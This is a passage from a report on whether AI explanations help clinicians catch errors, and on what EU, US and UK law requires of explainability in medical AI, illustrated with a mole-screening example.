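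Amann and colleagues had argued that explanations help clinicians notice systematic errors much more than random ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an older trial, tested explanations against systematic errors by deliberately including systematically biased AI models.

The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with sudden respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. HealthDay News (2023) reports that two of the cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' ordinary accuracy. For the cases with AI, 226 clinicians saw explanations and 231 did not, according to The Hospitalist, a news site for hospital doctors.

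Clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% higher with an unbiased model and explanations than without AI. This figure combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it isn't evidence that the explanation helped. With a biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent the fall.

This is stronger evidence about safety than the skin experiment provides for physicians, because these clinicians did reasonably well on their own and their accuracy had room to fall. It also counts against Amann and colleagues' argument, at least for the image-based explanations in the trial. A better explanation might have worked, but Jabbour says in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that developing one still requires a lot of work.

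Other studies also found wrong advice harmful, but their results on explanations were more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. One of its most robust findings was that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong. Individual clinicians often couldn't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but in some cases they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

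### Why people defer to written reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue, without reporting an experiment of their own, that written reasoning might encourage deference. Text in the form of human reasoning, they say, makes software look like something that can think, and so like something that could be given a judgement to make. On their account, people hand over the judgement if they also believe that the software knows more than they do. They then let its advice replace their own weighing of the evidence, instead of treating it as one piece of evidence among several.

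In one cited study, participants saw explanations that contradicted each other or conflicted with known medical facts. Many didn't notice the contradictions, and some who did notice a conflict with the facts assumed that the model was using knowledge they lacked. A doctor who reasons this way won't benefit even from a perfectly faithful explanation, because she will take a mistake it reveals as evidence of knowledge she lacks.

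An experiment outside medicine supports the worry about persuasion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was similar among people who read a neutral explanation and lower among those who read one written to persuade.

Lack and colleagues want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. The radiology results don't support going that far, since long reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably more likely to share GPT-4's mistakes than a short answer did. The evidence for deference is much stronger for lay people than for specialists working in their own field, and a family doctor assessing moles falls somewhere between those two groups.

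### Trust, accuracy and appropriate reliance

Many studies measure clinicians' opinions of the explanations. For example, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested three kinds of explanation on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery, and measured their acceptance of the advice, trust, satisfaction and how usable they found the system. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it came with an explanation.

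Such ratings can predict whether a hospital's staff will use a product, but not whether patients are safer, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. For example, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses, but *Beyond AI advice* found no gain in accuracy over plain advice in the melanoma data it analysed. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), does report a gain, so it is still unclear whether this kind of explanation improves accuracy.

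Accuracy is a better measure than trust, but it can hide whether doctors rely on a system appropriately, which matters for safety. Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of correct outputs that doctors follow and the share of wrong outputs that they overrule.

The mole case shows why one number is not enough. The software clears 232 moles that the family doctor finds suspicious, and 4 of these are melanomas. Suppose that she refers every patient whom either she or the software suspects. Now suppose that the software starts to explain why it cleared a mole, and that the explanations persuade her to send about half of those 232 patients home. The result depends on which half:

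| | Clearances she accepts despite her suspicion | Correct decisions per 1,000 patients | Melanomas sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 0 of 232 | 581 | 1 |
| Explanations that persuade her equally whether the software is right or wrong | 116 of 232 | 693 | 3 |
| Explanations that help her recognise its mistakes | 114 of 232 | 695 | 1 |

The last two rows differ in how many people go home with an undetected melanoma, with two more in the second row. A questionnaire about trust would hardly detect this difference, because she accepts the software's judgement about equally often in both rows. Overall accuracy would hardly show it either, since it differs by only 2 decisions in 1,000.

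Even then, explanations that merely persuade her might be better than none. They spare 114 people an unnecessary referral, and by her own weighting of the harms, the two extra misses are only as bad as 100 unnecessary referrals. Nobody can make this comparison unless the study reports misses and unnecessary referrals separately.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* stresses that relying on AI too little also harms patients. If a doctor ignored a correct melanoma flag because the heatmap looked odd to her, the patient would be no better off than if the software had missed the melanoma.

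Dermatologists may rely more on AI when it calls a lesion malignant than when it calls one benign. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to take a biopsy if AI called a lesion malignant that they had thought benign. When they thought a lesion was malignant and the AI called it benign, 73% said the AI's result would not make them less likely to take a biopsy. The study reports what dermatologists said they would do rather than what they did, but if they do act this way, their caution already protects patients from many of the melanomas that AI misses. An explanation that persuaded doctors to trust a benign result would weaken that protection.

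Few studies collect enough information to examine reliance properly. An earlier version of Jackson and colleagues' review found only five that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure of appropriate reliance, developed for a study in which sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, but only ten took part.

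### What the studies show together

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options, in medicine and elsewhere. In a comparison with 4,589 participants, people did better with AI help that included explanations than with no help. In another, with 7,706 participants, they did slightly better with explanations than with the same kind of AI help without them.

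The second comparison is the relevant one for explanation requirements, because much of the apparent success of explainable AI comes from the AI's answer, which people would also have had without the explanation. Haag found no significant difference between counterfactuals, examples and explanations that show which inputs mattered. He also found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small benefit may be an overestimate.

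Reviews that count studies look more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 24 of 33 studies reported a positive effect on clinicians' trust, and 23 of 34 a positive effect on their decisions. But such a count gives a tiny benefit the same weight as a large one and can't correct for researchers' tendency to publish successes. Only six of the studies explicitly measured safety. Two found that explanations improved it, two found that they made it worse, and two found mixed results or no effect.

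The evidence on language models is at an earlier stage. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians who worked with these models. Where researchers also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve the result. This agrees with the radiology experiment, in which GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had read its reasoning.

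### From test cases to real patients

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written cases or single images that a participant judges on a screen. Vignettes let researchers show everyone the same errors and know the right answer in advance, but they leave out much of what doctors normally use. The primary care physicians in the skin experiment couldn't touch the rash, ask how long it had been there or arrange a second visit. In a clinic they might have noticed more of the AI's mistakes.

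Other differences could make the real clinic more dangerous. In the lay experiment, half the photographs showed a melanoma, and the AI was wrong about one in six photographs. In the mole case, only one in 153 patients whom the software does not flag has melanoma. If the family doctor saw ten such patients a week, she would see a missed melanoma about once every 15 weeks. A test with 12 images can't show whether she would still be looking carefully after that long.

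It also can't show what she learns over time. Lack and colleagues point out that people learn how far to trust a washing machine's predicted finishing time by seeing how often it is right. The family doctor doesn't get this feedback about patients she sends home. If the software was wrong about one of them, she may not find out for a year, and by then the patient may be seeing someone else.

Studies closer to practice have mostly not examined explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies of AI for imaging at the patient's side, found two that showed clinicians an explanation. Neither tested whether the clinicians understood it or whether it changed their decisions.

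None of the experiments described here measured patient outcomes, and there seems to be no published trial comparing patients' health with and without explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, looked for signs that doctors relied too much on AI, but its patients were simulated. Wang and colleagues call for trials in routine care at several hospitals, with safety as a main outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, another review from September 2026, calls for prospective studies comparing predictions presented alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty.

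Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a company wanted to know whether its explanations make doctors send home three people with melanoma in every 1,000 patients instead of one. It would need roughly 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It would need more if it assigned whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to one version of the software. Assigning whole clinics would be the practical choice, because a doctor who learned from the explanations for some patients would apply that knowledge to the others.

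## What patients are owed

Trials can show whether explanations make doctors' decisions safer, but a patient may be entitled to information even if it doesn't improve his health, because the decision is about his body. The patient with the mole could claim a right to be told that his doctor used software, to understand enough to agree to the referral, or to challenge the result. People often call each of these a right to an explanation, but they require different information.

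### Being told that software was used

A doctor can tell a patient about the software in one sentence, without explaining the model. It is less clear when the doctor has to. Doctors don't mention the software inside a blood analyser, and few patients would want them to. Patients have a stronger claim to be told when the information could affect what they do next.

Suppose the software doesn't flag his mole. On the invented figures, his chance of melanoma is about 0.2% if the doctor also looked at the mole and found it harmless, but 0.7% if nobody looked. A patient who hears only that the check was clear can't tell which figure applies to him. If he knew that nobody had looked, he could ask the doctor to.

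Da Silva, who defends the use of unexplained AI, accepts that doctors should probably also tell patients when nobody can explain how a tool works, as they should with a new drug whose mechanism is unknown. He would have them disclose any odd results from tests of the tool too. Hearing that the tool has a known problem with blurred photographs is more useful to the mole patient than hearing that nobody can explain how it works, because he can ask for another photograph.

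### Understanding enough to consent

Bjerring and Busch, who devised the breast cancer example, argue that opaque systems undermine shared decision-making. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a professional duty to follow them unless they have a good reason not to.
2. These systems will often be opaque, so doctors won't be able to say why a system recommends a certain treatment.
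3. Shared decision-making requires doctor and patient to share the relevant information and weigh it together.
4. So doctors who follow such systems can't properly share decisions with their patients.

The usual reply is that patients already consent to treatments nobody fully understands. A patient can agree to take lithium because his doctor can tell him how often it helps, what harm it can do and what the alternatives are. Da Silva points out that consent rules don't require doctors to explain how a treatment works, and that such a requirement would rule out lithium.

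This shows that people can make an informed choice without knowing how something works. But a recommendation, unlike a treatment, depends on a goal, and a woman who hears that a system ranks the removal of both breasts first doesn't know what the system was designed to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, it predicts that cancer will return within ten years in 6% of women like her after that operation, and in 8% after a smaller operation with radiotherapy. A system built to minimise recurrence would rank the larger operation first, even if she would gladly accept a risk two percentage points higher to avoid it. She needs to know both predictions and the criterion used to rank the operations. The developer can tell her doctor this without explaining the network's calculations.

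The example also weakens the first step. The system's accuracy gives the doctor reason to believe the 6% and 8% figures, but it doesn't oblige her to recommend the larger operation, because that choice depends on what her patient cares about.

An explanation of the output could still help the patient find a mistake in her data. If she learned that the prediction depended heavily on a genetic mutation, she might point out that the test result was her sister's. A list of the data the system held about her would reveal the same mistake if she read it.

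Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests telling patients what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, what its main limitations are, and what else they could do. Developers could then test whether patients can answer these questions after an appointment. None of the answers requires explaining how the model works internally. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need, and Ankolekar warns that too much technical detail can lead patients to defer to the doctor.

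### Challenging a decision

Ploug and Søren Holm (who is not the Sune Holm of the Explanation View) think that an AI diagnosis is explainable if patients can contest it effectively. They set out thirteen specific requirements for information, in four groups. For the mole patient, these might lead to the following challenges:

| Information about | What the patient might learn | What he could ask for |
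|---|---|---|
| The use of data | The software used one photograph and nothing else | A new photograph, or attention to a change he has noticed |
| Possible bias | Few people with skin like his took part in the tests | An examination by a dermatologist |
| Performance | The software misses 5 melanomas in 50 | A second check if it clears his mole |
| The division of labour | The doctor relied on the software and didn't look herself | That she look at the mole |

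Ploug and Holm consider this requirement weaker than many definitions of explainability, and think developers can meet it without making a system less accurate. They also deny that it holds AI to a higher standard than doctors, because a patient can also reasonably ask a doctor what a diagnosis is based on and how often the doctor is wrong.

In the mole case, a challenge can succeed without anyone explaining the output, because a dermatologist can examine the mole and a pathologist can look at it under a microscope. But if software puts a patient behind forty others for an appointment, no comparable test can show whether he belongs there. To argue that he should be higher up, he needs to know what counted against him, which might be his age or a mistake in his record. A nurse who ranked the patients for her own reasons can tell him what they were, but if she only copied the software's ranking,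 the reasons have to come from the model.

### Reasons the public could accept

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that people, as citizens, are owed explainable systems. He relies on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires institutions to justify their decisions with reasons that people of different moral outlooks could accept. Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

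Critics object that human minds are opaque too. Maclure replies that society doesn't rely on individual minds alone. A judge may not know what really swayed her, but she has to give reasons, and a higher court can reject them. Maclure thinks no comparable institutions make up for the opacity of AI.

Da Silva answers that medicine has such institutions. Ethics boards review trials, regulators assess whether a device is safe and effective, and public health systems may study whether it is worth paying for. These bodies already approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and they can give public reasons for approving an opaque device. Da Silva admits that some products escape scrutiny and that the standards of evidence are often too low. But these faults also affect products without AI, so he would reform the institutions rather than ban unexplained software.

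He also thinks Maclure's argument faces a dilemma. If public reason requires an account of how the AI works, much of medicine fails the same standard. If it requires only good reasons for using the AI, well-tested opaque software can meet that requirement.

This is convincing for the mole software, since the doctor can give good reasons for using it and for the referral. It is less convincing for rationing, where Da Silva relies on a framework by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. The framework requires decisions to be public, based on relevant considerations and open to appeal, with regulation to enforce these requirements. Da Silva believes unexplained AI is compatible with these conditions.

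But suppose the software also ranks the 235 flagged patients for the 100 appointments that local dermatologists can offer. The clinic can publish its reason for using the ranking, for example that it finds melanomas sooner. The patient in 101st place will still ask whether anything relevant separates him from the patient in 100th. If nobody can tell whether the difference lies in their moles or in the lighting, the clinic can't answer him, and an appeal panel would have to rank the two patients again for its own reasons. For decisions like this, Maclure's requirement seems right unless such a panel exists.

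### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European law gives patients only some of these rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, and can give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

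A score can be a decision in this sense even if another organisation acts on it. In the 2023 *SCHUFA Holding* case, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a credit agency's automated score was an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

The most informative ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency owed her the mathematical formula, her data, the value it assigned to each factor,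 and the ranges of data that received the same value.

The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The agency also couldn't use the complexity of its calculation as an excuse. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

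The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the same standard applied to the mole software, it might be enough to tell the patient, "Without the ruler, the software would not have flagged your mole." The printout of every multiplication would not meet the standard, and neither would the caption "irregular border" if the border had not contributed to the flag.

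The judgment doesn't say how to describe the principles of a network that nobody can interpret. A developer can still describe the procedure and test how the output changes when the photograph changes. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this for a medical network.

Companies can't withhold information just by claiming it is a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

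### When a doctor makes the final decision

If the family doctor looks at the mole, considers the flag and decides to refer the patient, her decision isn't based solely on automated processing. So Article 22 doesn't apply, and the patient can't use the judgment to demand an explanation of the model. Ankolekar finds it paradoxical that human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

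It is less of a paradox if the doctor has her own reasons, because the patient can ask for them and she can reconsider. The patient is worse off with a doctor who approves whatever the software displays. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The busy doctor who sent home all 765 unflagged patients without looking at their moles would not meet that standard. Her patients could also cite *SCHUFA Holding* and argue that the software's output was the real decision, but that case concerned contracts, and it's unclear how far courts would extend it to medicine.

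If those clearances count as automated decisions that significantly affect patients, a clinic that quietly let the software make them might be breaking the law, however well it could explain the results. A photograph that a doctor takes to check for cancer is health data. Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases.

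The GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, no matter who makes the decision. The mole patient can therefore ask for the photograph and the recorded output and take both to another doctor.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right, which applies whether or not a human took part in the decision. Under Article 86 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page), a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. In this report's terms, this is closer to a justification of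 the decision than to an explanation of the model.

Ankolekar writes that patients have a legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, because the Act requires organisations to explain decisions shaped by high-risk systems. Ankolekar also writes that many clinical systems will be high-risk because they are medical devices. But the explanation requirement, in Article 86, covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices usually become high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I.

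In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), the lawyer Nils Lölfing explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if an independent assessor has to approve it. This is roughly the case for Class IIa and above in the EU's system of risk classes for devices. One of his examples is software that analyses scans to flag disease. That describes both the mole software and Ankolekar's example, an algorithm that finds a nodule on a lung scan and gives it an 87% probability of being malignant. Article 86 doesn't give the patient in either case a right to an explanation, so the claim that patients have a general right to one is wrong.

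Annex III does include some uses in healthcare. The list, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers systems with which public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risks and set prices for health insurance, and systems that classify emergency calls or sort emergency patients by urgency. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives these examples:

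- software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without making a clinical assessment
- software that assigns a level of urgency to calls to the emergency number 112
- software that divides limited hours of home care among the people entitled to it
- software that checks whether someone is eligible for a mammogram before suggesting an invitation.

Software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not on the list unless someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. So the right mostly covers decisions about access, which a patient can't settle by having another test. That limit makes some sense, but the right doesn't help a patient whose melanoma the software missed.

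Emergency triage is a borderline case. Under the draft guidelines that Eglovitch quotes, triage systems can be medical devices, and those that meet the conditions will be high-risk through Annex I. A system that ranks patients by assessing their symptoms might then fall under both annexes. The amended Act specifies which approval procedure the manufacturer must then follow, but it doesn't state that patients lose their right under Article 86. A patient could argue that the system is still on the Annex III list. The final guidelines, due by August 2027 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), may settle the question.

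### When the right applies

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. A July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the law it already applies.

A patient would have trouble using this right this year. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has itself been postponed, so a hospital could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Another provision exempts the operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If existing triage software places a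 patient at the back of the queue in October 2026, the hospital therefore has good grounds to dispute the patient's right, though a court could read these provisions differently.

### Two answers for the patient

None of this stops the family doctor from giving her patient a good answer when he asks why he has to see a specialist. She could say:

"I used a computer program that checks photographs of moles, and it flagged yours. About one in five of the moles it flags here turn out to be melanoma, and the rest are harmless. I can't tell by looking which yours is, and the program doesn't show what it reacted to, so I'd like a skin specialist to examine it. If you'd rather have another doctor look first, or you don't want to go, we can talk about that."

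This is adequate. It tells him that she used software, what the flag means for someone like him, why she recommends the referral and how he can question it. She admits that she can't explain the flag, but her reason for the referral doesn't depend on explaining it. If she had formed her own opinion of the mole, she would need to add it, since it would change the estimate of his chance of melanoma.

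She could also say, "The computer found an irregular border, which is typical of melanoma. It's 90% accurate, so you have to see a specialist."

This answer is shorter and sounds more like an explanation, but it is inadequate. Unless someone has tested what the software responded to, she doesn't know that the border caused the flag. The 90% is the software's sensitivity, but the patient will probably take it as his chance of having cancer. She also tells him that he has to go, although he is free to refuse.

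## What regulators and courts ask of developers and clinicians

The family doctor told her patient that the program doesn't show what its output was based on. A company that meets the other requirements can sell such a program in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, because device rules there don't currently require an explanation of every output. The company must still supply other information, and in the United States a good enough explanation can exempt some software from regulation entirely. If a patient is harmed, a court may also ask the doctor why she followed or overruled the software.

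### Software that a professional can check

A US law of December 2016 excluded some clinical decision support from the definition of a medical device. Companies can sell such software without the FDA's permission if it meets all four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for developers:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
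2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Explanation matters only for the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends four kinds of information for meeting it, though its guidance isn't binding and developers may find another way. Suppose a company sells the two-weight mole model as a calculator. The doctor measures the mole herself and types in its width and the patient's age. With invented details, the company could follow the recommendations like this:

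| What the FDA recommends | What the calculator could tell the doctor |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended user and the intended patients | For family doctors deciding whether an adult's mole needs a specialist's opinion |
| The inputs, how to obtain them and the quality they need | Age in years, and width in millimetres at the widest point |
| A plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results | A weighted sum, fitted to 4,000 moles from three clinics and tested on 2,000 from two others. Its accuracy on dark skin is unknown |
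| What is known and unknown about this patient | Width adds 2.48 and age adds 1.40, so the score is 3.88 and the cutoff is 3.5. The score ignores recent changes in the mole |

The FDA wants companies to provide this background information however complex the software is, even if it is proprietary. It also warns against overloading professionals with information and suggests putting the most useful facts first. Most of the background items also appear on the list by Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues.

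One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software uses a lung patient's age and average daily step count to suggest follow-up options, such as a chest scan. The doctor receives a plain-language summary of how the algorithm uses these two inputs, but the FDA doesn't ask for the formula. She also sees how the patient compares with similar people and whether step counts are missing for some days.

Another example fails. The software reads a woman's medical record, including findings from her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and described its purpose, users and outputs. But the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, how the cases divide by site, breast density and ethnicity, or which key variables influenced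 the recommendations.

A better manual would fix the first two faults. Fixing the third requires some explanation of the model, but the FDA doesn't say how good that explanation has to be, or whether a developer who displays Shapley bars has to test their fidelity. A general list of important variables might be enough, although the FDA adds that it helps professionals to see how the software applied its logic to the patient.

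The fourth criterion also sets no minimum accuracy, though developers should describe their validation results. Companies can ask the FDA whether their software is a device, or decide for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) records a public meeting in March 2026 at which an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that professionals can review the basis of an output. So the exemption relies on clinicians to notice errors, which many of them failed to do in the experiments on explanations.

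### Time to check

A doctor also needs time to review a recommendation. The FDA therefore says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion. It argues that automation bias increases when people must act before they can consider other information. Under this interpretation, an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device.

Whether the FDA regulates predictive software can depend on how soon the predicted event would happen. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future heart and circulation problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the software if it predicts such an event in the next 24 hours. But at the March meeting, an FDA official said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails the criterion. The law firm Covington notes that the agency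 still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

This rule seems harsh on simple tools, but it is defensible. An alarm based on the invented sepsis score would be a device, even though the score is a table with four entries that a doctor can read in seconds. The doctor needs more time to decide whether the 45% applies to her patient, because she has to consider what else could explain his fever and low blood pressure.

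The FDA's 2022 guidance already treated time-critical software as a device, under the third criterion. The 2026 version moved this point to the fourth criterion, but according to Covington, the FDA's approach did not change. The 2026 version also puts more emphasis on making information usable.

The larger change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA expected software to list options, even where only one made clinical sense. It still interprets the law that way, but it no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues showed that lists weren't clearly safer than single answers.

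### Software that analyses images

The exemption doesn't cover the mole software, because any software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, and the FDA counts skin photographs as medical images. One of the FDA's examples is software that calculates how irregular a lesion is from a picture and identifies it as malignant or benign, which fails the first three criteria. The mole software would still fail the first criterion if it came with a perfectly faithful heatmap or used a readable model instead of the network.

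Even the calculator, whose formula the doctor can follow step by step, would become a device if it measured the mole in a photograph, because the FDA treats measuring something in an image as analysing the image. If the doctor measures the mole herself, the calculator may be exempt, provided its single answer qualifies for the new enforcement policy.

Most image classifiers need the FDA's authorisation before they go on sale. Depending on the risk and what is already on the market, the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing device or that it is safe and effective. The evidence consists mainly of performance studies. The FDA authorised DermaSensor, for example, despite its proprietary algorithm.

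US law therefore requires more explanation from software that the FDA doesn't test than from software that it does. This makes sense if testing and explanation can replace each other. A doctor can compare a suggested treatment with the guideline it comes from, but she can't check a network's reading of a photograph in the same way, so somebody has to test it. But tests and explanations reveal different faults, so neither can fully replace the other.

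### A language model that reads only notes

The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to language models. Suppose the family doctor types in a description of the mole, its history and the patient's age, and a model lists three possible diagnoses with reasons. The model probably meets the first three criteria, because it doesn't analyse an image, works with medical information and gives a professional several options. It would count as a device if she also uploaded the photograph, or if the company intended it for patients.

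Asked about language models at the March meeting, an FDA official said they may meet the fourth criterion if they sufficiently enable professionals to review the basis for the recommendations. The guidance mentions AI as one method a developer might describe but doesn't address medical chatbots, so Covington's description of it as silent on AI is nearly right.

How useful a model's written reasons are depends on what "basis" means. If it means the reasons that support a recommendation, the model could cite a guideline and show which of the patient's findings match it. The doctor could check both, even if the model had arrived at the diagnosis in some other way. If "basis" means whatever produced the recommendation, the model's written reasons would be poor evidence of it, because they may have had little effect on the answer.

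The FDA's text supports both readings. The FDA asks for sources that professionals can identify and understand, which fits the first, but faults the mammogram software for not revealing the variables that influenced it, which fits the second. The first reading suits the criterion's purpose better, since a guideline the doctor can check lets her rely on her own judgement. But if the model didn't use her note that the mole had bled, a correct citation for a harmless diagnosis wouldn't reveal the omission unless she compared it with her notes.

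Developers may also struggle to describe the training data, because many build their products on another company's model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA sees this problem in generative AI devices. If the developer doesn't know what data the model was trained on, the doctor can't judge whether that data represents her patients.

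The FDA is still deciding what to require of generative AI that counts as a device. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency is considering a "competency-based approach" inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed.

Mondaq describes a two-stage evaluation. Benchmarks would first test clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The developer would then have to show that the device works in real or clinically representative conditions, for example by testing it on past patients' data or, where warranted, in a prospective study. The FDA would judge the model by its behaviour, much as it judges image classifiers by their performance.

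The paper isn't guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA gave two generative tools for reading chest X-rays "breakthrough" status in 2026, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* points out that that status isn't permission to sell them.

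### Transparency principles and the United Kingdom

US, Canadian and British regulators have agreed on a set of principles for medical devices that use machine learning, which appear in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to relevant audiences. They define "logic" as information about how the device reached an output, and "explainability" as the degree to which that logic can be explained in a way that a person can understand.

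The regulators recommend describing a device's purpose, performance, risks and training data. They also recommend disclosing known biases and failures, and naming any patient groups poorly represented in the data. They say describing the model's logic is valuable too, but only "when this information is available and easily understood".

Under these principles, the maker of the mole software should report that few people with dark skin took part in its tests. It could also program the screen to warn the doctor when a ruler is in the picture. It doesn't have to offer a heatmap, which is sensible because an unfaithful one could mislead her. But the principles should also include a recommendation, now missing, that companies show that any explanations they offer are faithful.

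The British regulator, the MHRA, published the same principles in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) as guidance that creates no legal duties. The binding rules, in the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, have no exemption for software whose basis a professional can review, so even the mole calculator would probably be a medical device in Britain. These rules may change for generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK regulators discussed more suitable frameworks at a conference in Boston.

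### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act

EU law has no such exemption either. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, the Court of Justice held that software was a medical device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software that can be exempt.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for "deployers", here the clinic, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to cover, among other things:

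- the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it
- foreseeable uses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people, and relevant information about its data
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output
- the measures that allow people to oversee it.

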